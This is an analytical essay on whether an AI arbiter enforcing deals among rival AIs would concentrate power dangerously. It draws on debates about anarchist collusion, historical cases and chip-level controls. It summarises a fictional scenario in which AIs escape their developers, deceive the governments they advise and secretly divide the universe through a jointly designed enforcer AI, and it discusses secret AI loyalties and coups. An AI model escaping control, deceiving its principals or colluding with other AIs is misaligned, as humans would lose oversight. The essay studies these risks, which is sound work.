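Evenly matched agencies that can agree on a judge may also be able to collude. Tyler Cowen (1992) made this argument in *Law as a Public Good* about agencies able to settle disputes peacefully. Unlike a supermarket, which can ignore its rivals, a protection agency is not much use to its clients if other agencies ignore its decisions. The agencies therefore need a network, and a network that can punish outlaws can punish honest newcomers in the same way. Its members could divide up the territory and collect what amounts to a tax.

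David Friedman (1994), in *Law as a Private Good*, replied that agencies need only contracts between pairs, much like those between grocery shops and their suppliers. In their survey of this literature, *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, Powell and Stringham (2009) explain his reasoning that contracts between pairs do not help a whole industry collude.

Cowen, in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, answered that protection agencies, unlike grocers, can use force against anyone who undercuts the cartel. Friedman also expected there to be too many agencies for collusion, but Cowen replied that today's many police forces still cooperate to keep rivals out. For Cowen, the relevant number is how many bodies can make a final decision. By that standard, a world with a hundred AIs and one final arbiter has only one independent source of power.

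Cowen and Sutter (1999) widened the argument beyond protection in *The Costs of Cooperation*. They argued that the conditions that let people supply public goods, such as the ability to penalise those who don't contribute, also support business cartels and racial discrimination.

Bryan Caplan had already found a gap in this reasoning. His *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) distinguishes a boycott that benefits each person who joins it from one that benefits only the group. An agency that loses 5 whenever it deals with a cheat will avoid cheats without any pressure. But if it could gain 2 by dealing with an honest newcomer, it will shut the newcomer out only if the other agencies threaten it. Caplan and Stringham (2003) used the same distinction in their reply, *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, to argue that arbitration is self-enforcing and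 collusion is not. For example, American banks in the nineteenth century joined clearing houses that checked whether members were solvent, but the clearing houses did not succeed in fixing interest rates.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accepted that fixing prices takes more organisation than arbitrating, but pointed out that arbitrating takes quite a lot too. Somebody has to decide who belongs to the network, who may act as arbitrator, which rules apply and when to expel a member. A network that can do all this can also refuse to arbitrate with newcomers.

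They describe a dispute as a game of chicken, in which each agency would most like to press its claim while the other backs down, but would rather back down than fight. Suppose winning a dispute is worth 4 to an agency, backing down is worth 2, and a fight leaves each with 1. Two members who let an arbitrator decide, and win equally often, get 3 on average. A newcomer without access to arbitration gets 2 if it always backs down and 1 if it always fights, so it will struggle to keep clients. A member facing a newcomer that backs down gets 4, more than the average of 3 it would get from fair arbitration, so in this case members gain by shutting the newcomer out.

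Where it doesn't, the network can threaten expulsion. If membership is worth 10 and a secret deal with a newcomer brings in 2, the threat works as long as the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. Cowen and Sutter think discovery would be fairly easy, because the network only has to watch the arbitrators. They also suggest that if two-thirds of the members can expel the rest, that majority can force the others to change their laws.

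They give two historical examples, merchant guilds and the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA). Merchant guilds formed to protect travelling traders from princes who seized their goods. A guild had to threaten members with expulsion to keep them from breaking a boycott, and many guilds later used the same organisation to restrict competition. The NCAA began in the early 1900s to reduce violence in American college football, and in 1952 it approved measures to punish colleges that paid their players.

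Medieval Iceland is better evidence for Friedman's side. It had courts but no executive, and people could change their chieftain without moving house. Powell and Stringham, summarising Friedman's study, say the system lasted more than 300 years. By the early thirteenth century, however, a few families had gathered most of the chieftaincies. They fought a long civil war, and the plural order ended in 1262–64, when the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler.

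### What carries over to AIs

The case for collusion depends on how badly members need the network. Caplan lists conditions that make a network strong: its members constantly make small transactions with each other, it owns something they can't supply for themselves, people designed its rules instead of inheriting them, and its members have little business outside it. He thinks a network of protection agencies would be weak by nearly all these measures, because most crime is local, legal traditions are old, and a firm cut off from the network could still guard buildings.

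AI agents in the markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose would be at the other extreme. They would make huge numbers of small deals under newly written rules, and an agent removed from the central directory could not trade there. The tamper-proof log used to catch cheats would also show when a member dealt with an outsider, so the chance of discovery would be close to 100 per cent. A treaty among a handful of leading AIs is harder to classify. These AIs would have few dealings with each other, mostly large ones that pairs could settle by themselves, but they might all depend on the same inspection system.

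Such a treaty may also be meant to exclude newcomers. Cowen and Caplan both treat excluding an honest competitor as an abuse, but an agreement to prevent the spread of dangerous AI has to exclude new developers, including honest ones. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the members were protecting the world or themselves. The members' power to remove the arbiter wouldn't reassure outsiders much, since the members would have little reason to use it on their behalf.

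Values might prevent some of this. An article in Mises Daily objects that Cowen and Sutter overlook ideology, and Caplan suggests that if ideology helps sustain governments, it could also help restrain them. Friedman didn't rely completely on ideology. In a passage that the Libertarian Institute quotes, he concedes that anarchist institutions can't guarantee that "protectors will never become rulers", though he expects them to reduce the protectors' power. For AIs, training could in principle serve the same purpose as ideology, if developers knew how to make an AI refuse to join a cartel and keep refusing as it grew more capable.

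In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a compromise that closely resembles the arbiter people now imagine for AIs. Private agencies would do the judging and most of the enforcement, and a central power would have only two tasks: stopping the agencies from colluding and defending against invasion. He thought the central power might keep to these tasks if the public regarded them as its only legitimate ones.

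Others in the debate were less sure that such limits can last. Powell and Stringham report Randall Holcombe's argument that stronger groups will always impose a government, so people should set up a limited one first. Peter Leeson and Stringham replied that if force decides everything, nothing keeps a limited government limited. Public opinion restrains governments to some extent, because they need soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. An arbiter that ran on its own machines would need less cooperation, so public opinion would restrain it less.

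### Whether a world state is coming anyway

Alexander Wendt reached a conclusion similar to Nozick's, but about states, in his 2003 article *Why a World State Is Inevitable*. He expected a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence to form within one or two hundred years. He argued that states find it harder to protect themselves alone as weapons become more destructive. He also argued that people and states struggle to be recognised as equals, and that any arrangement that denies some of them this recognition remains unstable. He thought collective security would be a stage towards a world state, which could leave national armies in place if it could command a joint response to threats.

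Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that Wendt's theory leaves too little room for choice, even though Wendt himself had argued that anarchy is what states make of it. Leaders who see a world state coming can decide to resist it. The pressure from weapons seems likely to apply to AIs too, but nobody knows whether AIs would care about recognition. Even if Wendt is right, his world state might not be a singleton in the narrow sense. If national armies would obey their own governments in a crisis, the member states could still remove the central authority together.

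### The Delian League and SWIFT

In 478 BC, after the Greeks drove back a Persian invasion, Athens and many smaller cities formed an alliance to continue the war. Historians call it the Delian League because its treasury was on the island of Delos. Athens commanded the fleet and decided which members would supply ships and which would pay money.

More and more members chose to pay instead of supplying ships. Thucydides blamed them for what followed, since their money built up the Athenian navy while they lost the means to resist it. When Naxos tried to leave, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos rebelled in 465 and had to give up its ships and pull down its walls. The treasury moved to Athens in 454, and by 431 Chios and Lesbos were the only members still supplying ships.

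The league shows how an enforcer's strength can come from its members, though Athens was the leading power from the start, not a neutral body that later went bad. If the five AIs each hand over a tenth of their power, the arbiter has 10 units and they keep 90. That is barely enough to restrain the two strongest, since the arbiter and the other three have 50.5 units against 49.5. If they each hand over half, the arbiter is as strong as all of them together. Members could reach that point gradually if they find it more convenient to contribute resources to enforcement than to take part in it. Athens never became a singleton because Sparta and Persia were outside the league, and together they defeated Athens in 404 BC. An arbiter whose members included every powerful AI would have no such outsiders.

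In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative to send each other payment instructions in a standard form. SWIFT has no army and doesn't hold or move money, but banks find it very difficult to make international payments without it.

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, uses SWIFT as a main example of how states exploit the central points of global networks. A state with authority over such a point can watch what passes through it or cut others off. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's payment records by subpoena. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although the European Union opposed the American sanctions.

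SWIFT became useful as a monitor and an enforcer because nearly everyone depended on it and governments had legal power over the people who ran it. The banks that created it had not planned this. It isn't a singleton, because Russia and China have built alternatives and governments could shut it down if they agreed to. But a system that recorded what every large cluster of AI chips was doing, and could block any of them, would be in a similar position. Whoever controlled it could disable a much stronger AI, even though the system itself might have almost no strength in a fight.

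### Consensus-1

AIs might deliberately design an arbiter instead of gradually ending up with one. Three AIs do this in the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026).

By December 2027 in the story, Elara-3 works for the United States and more or less shares its goals. Deep-2 advises the Chinese government but secretly pursues its own goals. Agent-4, which also has its own goals, has escaped from an American company, and more than a dozen countries are running copies of it. Deep-2's predecessor and Agent-4 had begun cooperating in October without an arbiter. They combined their copies into one organisation, and neither could seize power without the other.

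This no longer works when Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to deal with Elara-3. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and the United States has enough computing power to leave them far behind. But the two could do terrible damage in a war, so all three AIs prefer a deal. Elara-3 gets Earth and, on behalf of the United States and its allies, a quarter of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of the rest and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get more than their share of power would suggest because Elara-3 is more anxious to avoid a war.

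The commitment problem is extreme in this deal, since Elara-3 might soon be strong enough to take everything back. The AIs therefore design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. In public, Consensus-1 will enforce an arms control treaty between governments. It will also uphold the division of the universe, which only the highest levels of the American government know about.

To do this, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Factories need nearly a year to make enough new chips that can run only Consensus-1. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. The economy is in disarray, and some people fear it will collapse. Later, tamper-resistant devices let inspectors confirm that a data centre isn't training AI, and more chips come back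 into use. By the end of 2028 Consensus-1 is running on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

The earlier sums suggest that an arbiter between two sides needs much less than this. If the American side has 55 units of power and the other side 45, an arbiter with 11 could stop either of them from overpowering the other. Consensus-1 probably needs more because either side, with enough unsupervised chips, could train a much stronger AI and make those numbers obsolete. It therefore has to control the chips themselves. The speed limit then keeps anyone from catching up with Consensus-1.

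With the inspection devices in place, the governments could instead have kept the ban on AI research and done without Consensus-1. They would have had to give up faster progress for as long as the ban lasted, and the AIs would have had no guarantee of their shares of space. So in the scenario, the members need such a strong arbiter partly because they want AI to keep advancing.

A story can't show that rival AIs would act like this. Its author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations' interests, and found problems with both, but wasn't sure whether those problems reflected reality or a lack of imagination. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's war games.

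### Bostrom on unification by treaty

Bostrom considered this route to a singleton in chapter 11 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Powerful agents in a multipolar world would have a lot to gain from a treaty that spared them wars and wasteful competition, but it would be hard to agree on terms and to make sure that everyone kept to them. Two nuclear powers might both be better off without their weapons, for example, but each would fear that the other had hidden some, and inspectors might steal secrets. Bostrom didn't assume that AI would make compliance easier to check, because it would improve concealment as well as inspection.

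The scenario largely avoids the inspection problem by replacing the hardware. If a chip can run only Consensus-1, inspectors don't have to check what else it is running, but someone still has to find undeclared chips. Intelligence agencies in the story hope they have kept these below 5 per cent of the total.

Checking the arbiter is harder. The AI Futures Project compares Consensus-1 to a government that people obey so that their neighbours can't rob them, and stresses that everyone needs to be able to trust it. The three AIs trust it because they designed it, though even they aren't entirely sure they gave it the right goals. Most governments trust it because they don't understand what it is for. China's leaders realise too late that their own adviser has betrayed them, and they later lose power. The treaty is therefore fair to the AIs that could read the arbiter's design, and the arbiter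 favoured them from the day it was switched on.

### Whether anyone could remove it

In the narrow sense, Consensus-1 is a singleton if all the others together could not remove it. It clearly isn't one in early 2028, when hardly any of the new chips exist and any major government could wreck the treaty by leaving.

By the end of that year the answer is less clear. Consensus-1 has most of the world's AI computing power, so the other AIs probably couldn't defeat it in a contest between AIs. But people still own the power stations and could cut off its electricity. They would lose most of their AI services, since the new chips can run only Consensus-1, but they survived a similar loss a few months earlier. The main difficulty would be getting enough governments to act at the same time, when all the AIs advising them want Consensus-1 to stay.

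In the decades that follow, robots do much of the work and the AIs spread through space, where no government can turn off their power. At some point Consensus-1 becomes a singleton, even if it never does anything except enforce the agreement. Nobody has to decide that it should, and there may be no particular day on which people could notice the change. Its strength alone doesn't determine whether its rule would then be bad, or whether dividing it into separate bodies would help.

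The three AIs could have tried to avoid this with an off-switch that needed a separate key from each of them. All three could then have removed the arbiter, so it would not have been a singleton, but no two could have used the switch against the third. The switch would have to work against an arbiter with more computing power than its designers, and the humans would need their own key to benefit from it. The designers would also have had a reason to leave the switch out, because an AI that stole the other keys could cancel the agreement whenever that suited it.

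## Whether the arbiter brings back the dangers of concentrated power

An arbiter that nobody can remove might still do no harm. Consensus-1, the AI that enforces a treaty in the AI Futures Project's scenario, could keep the peace for thousands of years and leave people free in every other way. So the last premise of the argument, that a singleton has the dangers that having many AIs was meant to avoid, needs a separate argument.

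### What can go wrong under a single power

Bostrom, who thinks that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, points out that a bad one would have no neighbours, so "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run state's neighbours may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Their inventions may also reach it, and their success may encourage its reformers.

Soviet biology shows how independent countries can help correct one another's mistakes. In 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, who believed that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Geneticists abroad continued their research, and when Lysenko lost his position in 1965, Soviet biologists had 17 years of foreign work to learn from. If the ban had covered the whole world, there would have been no such work and much less evidence that the ban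 was a mistake.

Kant raised this worry about states in the 1790s. In *Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that separate states, though always in danger of war, are better than a universal monarchy, in which one state outgrows its neighbours and absorbs them. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a despotism that has crushed everything good in its subjects finally collapses into anarchy. He preferred a peace that rests on the balance and lively competition of many powers to the peace of despotism, "on the graveyard of freedom".

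AI undermines part of this argument. A monarch in Kant's day might have waited months to hear of a distant revolt and had to trust local governors to put it down, whereas an AI arbiter could run copies of itself everywhere. A universal monarchy might then hold together. This would be worse for its subjects, because the despotism Kant feared would at least come to an end. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be stable forever if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge.

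An arbiter could bring back four dangers of concentrated power. One error could ruin everything, a few people could capture the arbiter, people could have no way to leave and no better example to point to, and the arrangement could become permanent.

### An arbiter with one rule and one power

Suppose an arbiter has one rule, that nobody may train an AI above a certain size without permission, and one power, to switch off the chips of anyone who breaks it. It doesn't collect taxes or decide what people may read, so it is safer than a ruler of everything in some respects, but not in all.

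An arbiter should make fewer disastrous errors than a ruler because it decides fewer things. If every major decision has a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a ruler that makes 100 of them has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one, while an arbiter that makes 5 has about a 5 per cent chance. However, the arbiter's actions can affect much more than it is meant to govern. If hospitals, banks and power grids all depend on AI chips, one false alarm could stop them everywhere at once. If the size limit is too generous, it exposes every country to the same danger at once.

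Under a narrow arbiter, countries could also still differ over most things, such as taxes, schools and religion, and people could still move between them. But countries could not differ on the subject the arbiter controls. If its limit ruled out a harmless kind of AI that would have cured diseases, no country could try it and prove the arbiter wrong. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within it, and an arbiter could do something similar by licensing a few closely watched exceptions.

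A narrow mandate protects least against capture. A group that gained control of the switch wouldn't need wider powers, because it could exempt its own AI project, turn off everybody else's, and take the rest of what it wanted once it was far enough ahead. The arbiter's mandate would still contain only one rule, but nobody could enforce it.

### Capture by a few people

Until now, capturing a powerful institution has taken many helpers, any of whom might refuse. Income is also spread out, with no country earning more than a quarter of the world's total and no company earning as much as 1 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

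*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three ways AI could let a small group do without the helpers. The leaders of an institution could replace its staff with AIs loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AIs that other people use. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves.

An arbiter looks vulnerable to all three dangers. Its director could command thousands of AI inspectors, none of which would ever leak a document or resign in protest. The company that trained the inspectors could secretly make them overlook its own projects. And an arbiter strong enough to restrain every other AI would have exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires. The secret loyalty may be the worst of these, because the members could go on trusting the arbiter until it acted on that loyalty.

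The usual safeguards may also be too slow. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar doubted that checks and balances that evolved over centuries, at human speeds, will carry over naturally to AI. A court that takes a year to hear a complaint can restrain a human official but does little to limit an AI workforce that can finish the job in a week.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from the newsletter of the research group Forethought, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so that AIs reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who gives those two assumptions together a 60 per cent chance should therefore put the risk from this route at about 14 per cent, and then add the risk from AIs that nobody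 controls. The estimate has wide ranges around it and combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and can stop it.

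That is an argument for an arbiter, because no body above the strongest governments has the power over them that they have over companies. But the same heads of government could try to capture the arbiter too. If 20 officials directed an arbiter that nobody could remove, that would arguably be the outcome the estimate describes.

### One AI or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a simple, non-political argument for plurality. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will be friendly. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about 10 per cent of them will be friendly and can advocate for humanity. They think humans would probably do better in the second case, where humans could also matter as members of a coalition.

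A larger group is more likely to include an aligned AI only if the AIs can turn out differently from each other. If each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, a group of 5 has a 41 per cent chance of containing at least one aligned AI, and a group of 20 has an 88 per cent chance. But if they all share the flaws of similar training, a thousand AIs may be no better than one, because either all of them are aligned or none are.

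Having advocates also doesn't guarantee that humans are safe. Aligned AIs with 10 per cent of all power can protect humans if the other 90 per cent is divided among rivals who need their help. They can't do much if the rest form a single bloc, and they may be as dispensable as Poland was to the neighbours who partitioned it in 1772. Many AIs are the better choice only if humans' chance of surviving among them is above 10 per cent, and the thought experiment doesn't show that it is.

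Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that long wars among AIs could kill humans as bystanders, and that if such wars are likely enough, it could be safer to gamble once on a single AI. Even a small risk becomes large when it is repeated. If humans living among rival AIs face a 2 per cent risk of extinction every year, their chance of surviving a century is about 13 per cent.

An arbiter changes the comparison because it is supposed to reduce the yearly risk while leaving many AIs in place. Suppose a good arbiter cuts the risk from 2 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent, and a bad one destroys humanity. Humans then have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century under a good arbiter, compared with 13 per cent without one, so they should want an arbiter if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of being good. But if the yearly risk without an arbiter is only 0.2 per cent, humans already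 have an 82 per cent chance of lasting the century, and they should want an arbiter only if it has more than about a 90 per cent chance of being good.

So much of the disagreement about arbiters may be about how dangerous the world would be without one. People who expect constant crises among AIs can reasonably accept an arbiter that others would consider reckless. The sums also use fixed odds of the arbiter turning out well, but those odds would be better if the members had time to test it and worse if they had to build it in a hurry.

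### Why an AI arbiter might never weaken

So far, all powerful institutions have declined or changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could end this pattern. They think it would make it feasible to build an institution that competently pursues a fixed set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Institutions have become unstable in the past when foreign powers intervened, leaders grew old and died, or new technologies and social changes favoured new values. Stalin's rule, for example, ended with his death in 1953, and within three years his successor was denouncing him to the Communist Party. An AI doesn't age, and if an arbiter were set above every powerful actor, no foreign power could intervene against it. It could also foresee many social changes and, if it had the power, prevent the ones that threatened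 it. Rebellion from within would also be less likely if the arbiter's staff were copies that shared its aims.

An AI can also store its goals exactly, whereas people reinterpret a constitution in every generation. Suppose each stored copy has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged in any year, and the arbiter compares its copies once a year and repairs any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong about a given detail is at most about one in 3,400 a year. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. A few more copies would make the risk negligible on almost any timescale, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

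Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such stability is feasible, not that it will happen. The arbiter's designers would first have to be able to specify its goals and instil them, and an arbiter with unreliable goals might drift or break down.

Permanence is also part of an arbiter's purpose. Rivals who fear that one of them will soon be strong enough to break its promises want an enforcer that will still be there when that happens. An arbiter that expired after ten years would give everyone a reason to start preparing for war by year nine. To get a lasting guarantee, the members have to give up some of their freedom to change their minds.

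The harm a permanent arbiter does depends on what it makes permanent. *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions, credits Riedel with the idea that values are locked in when a singleton based on artificial general intelligence holds them and they never change. By this definition, an arbiter whose only value is a ban on using engineered plagues would lock in very little, and few people would object. Consensus-1 also has a short list of duties, but one of them is to uphold a division of the universe that three AIs agreed on in secret, and a single rule about who owns what can settle almost everything.

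### A union without a sovereign

If the danger is a single body that nobody can remove, the obvious remedy is to divide it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), offers the early United States as a precedent. He argues that people need protection both from anarchy among states and from a ruler above them, and that the American union provided both for a while. The states gave up the right to make war on each other, but no government was sovereign. Authority belonged to the people as a whole, who had split it between the states and a federal government that was itself divided into three branches.

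Military force was also divided between the federal government and the states. In 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 men in a country of 31 million. To raise a larger force, the president had to call on militias that the states organised. This made the federal government an arbiter and clearly not a singleton, since it could act against one rebellious state if most of the others agreed but couldn't have conquered them all.

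For decades, the US states where slavery was legal and the states where it wasn't had roughly equal numbers in the Senate, until California joined as a free state in 1850 and upset the balance. Seven slave states left the union after Abraham Lincoln won the election of 1860. When he asked the remaining states for 75,000 militiamen to put down the rebellion, four more left instead of sending troops. At least 620,000 soldiers died in the civil war that followed, and the federal government came out of it much stronger.

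The union of American states lasted a little over 70 years, which is fairly long for an arrangement of this kind, before it broke over slavery, the question that divided its members most. An arbiter made of many parts is likely to be weakest when those parts are most divided. The peace also harmed people who had no say in the bargain that kept the states together. By 1860, nearly four million people were enslaved in the union. If AIs ever design a union of their own, humans could likewise be harmed by a bargain they had no say in.

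Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply separated powers and federalism to AI. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside people, states and enterprises, and want the four to check one another. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, since it relies on institutions that already divide power. An arbiter for the whole world would include governments that lack such institutions and don't want them.

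### Who guards the guardians

Dividing an arbiter raises the old problem of who guards the guardians, the subject of the economist Leonid Hurwicz's 2007 Nobel lecture. Economists often assume that someone will enforce the rules they design. But enforcers have interests of their own, so they need guardians, who need guardians in turn. Hurwicz thought the series could stop if it reached people who would step in because they cared about the rule itself, even when doing so harmed their own interests.

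An AI might be an unusually good guardian of this kind, if developers knew how to give it that motive and how to prove to everyone that they had. At present they can do neither reliably. The alternative is a circle of guardians in which A watches B, B watches C and C watches A. No guardian is at the top, but the circle is useless if all three collude.

Barry Weingast, an economist who helped develop the law merchant model, wrote a 1997 article on democracy and the rule of law that models how citizens can restrain a ruler. The ruler can stay in power with the support of one group of citizens, but falls if all the groups resist together. The ruler can therefore rob one group and leave the others alone. Citizens can prevent this only if they agree on what counts as an abuse and expect each other to resist it, even when they aren't the victims.

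Suppose an arbiter takes 3 units from one of its two members and offers the other 1 of them not to resist. The two members could remove the arbiter by resisting together, but each would lose 1 unit. The bystander does better in the short run by taking the bribe, because it gains 1 unit instead of losing 1. But if the arbiter then picks a victim at random every year and bribes the other member, the bystander will lose an average of 1 unit a year. After three more years, it will on average be worse off than if it had resisted.

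Weingast's main historical case is England. In the early 1680s the Crown attacked the Whigs' political strongholds with Tory support. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 the two parties united to remove him. The Bill of Rights that followed listed things no monarch could do, which made it much easier for both parties to recognise the next abuse.

Overreach is easier to recognize when an arbiter's powers are narrow. A ruler with many powers can claim that a new demand falls under one of them, but if an arbiter may only turn off chips that are training oversized models, everyone will know it has exceeded its powers when it turns off a rival's bank. The members must also still be able to resist, though, and an AI arbiter might disable one of them so quickly and completely that the other has no ally left.

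### Chips that need several signatures

Engineers might be able to build the division of power into AI chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip. The second processor could block a very large training job unless several states had approved it with cryptographic signatures. It could also block the chip if new software did not arrive every few months.

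The members would then share the switch, and there would be no separate agency to capture. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. The devices would have to withstand tampering by governments, and nobody has yet built one that the major powers would all trust.

Somebody also has to decide how many signatures to require. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from a system in which every major state must sign each change to the rules, so that no group of states can turn the rules against another member. But any state could then demand concessions by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could block the next update and let everyone else's chips shut down.

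One proposed safeguard would let a majority extend the old rules when the members can't agree on new ones. But if there are only three blocs, two of them could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Another safeguard is a set of small computations that the chips would always allow, whatever the signatories decided. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. It would limit what a captured arbiter could do to ordinary users, though it would be hard to build into early versions.

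To illustrate the trade-off, suppose five key-holders control the arbiter. An outside group has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each of them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable in an emergency, with all these chances independent.

| Keys needed to act | Chance of capture | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
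| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring any three of the five key-holders to agree seems sensible. It makes capture about eleven times less likely than with a single key-holder, and the arbiter can still nearly always act. Requiring all five almost rules out capture but leaves the arbiter unable to act in about 40% of emergencies. This inability could be fatal if an attack takes days to prepare, as it does in some versions of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

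The members can require different numbers of keys for different decisions. Three might be enough to stop an attack, which is urgent, while giving the arbiter a new power can wait and could require all five. They might require only two keys to suspend the arbiter for a month, which would make it easier to remove but would also let two enemies of the treaty paralyse it at a critical moment.

All of this assumes that the key-holders fail independently. If all five are AIs running the same model, whatever corrupts one corrupts the rest, and the chance of capture goes back to 10 per cent however many keys the rules require. Even a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that affects all five raises the chance of capture from 0.9 per cent to 2.8 per cent when three keys are required. Most of the danger then comes from the shared flaw, so adding more key-holders of the same kind would hardly help.

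It would be better for the key-holders to differ in how they work and whom they answer to. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that passes everything through two security processors, one from each of two blocs that distrust each other, and locks if their outputs don't match. Choosing a mixture of governments, courts and AIs from rival developers would apply the same idea to key-holders. The calculation may also overstate the danger, because three corrupt key-holders are a threat only if they work for the same side.

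### The dispute over handing authority to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether AI should ever hold authority of this kind. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, as long as it does so safely. They reason that once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

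Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to an Axios report on the day it was published, saying it was absurd to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report.

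Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, but he often favours letting it carry out a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An AI arbiter would do both. Checking millions of chips for forbidden training runs is a task, and AI would probably do it better than human inspectors, but deciding that a government has broken a treaty and turning off its computers is governing. If a violation can become dangerous within hours, people may not have time to step in between the AI detecting it and turning off the computers.

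Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Everyone in the dispute says that humans should keep the final say, but none has yet explained how this would work for a body that has to act faster than humans can.

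One answer is to have AI monitor for violations and let people hold the keys. But the key-holders would have to understand what they were signing. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within 5 to 20 years humans will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Key-holders in that position would have to ask an AI whether the evidence of a violation was sound. If all five asked the same AI, its makers would effectively control all five keys.
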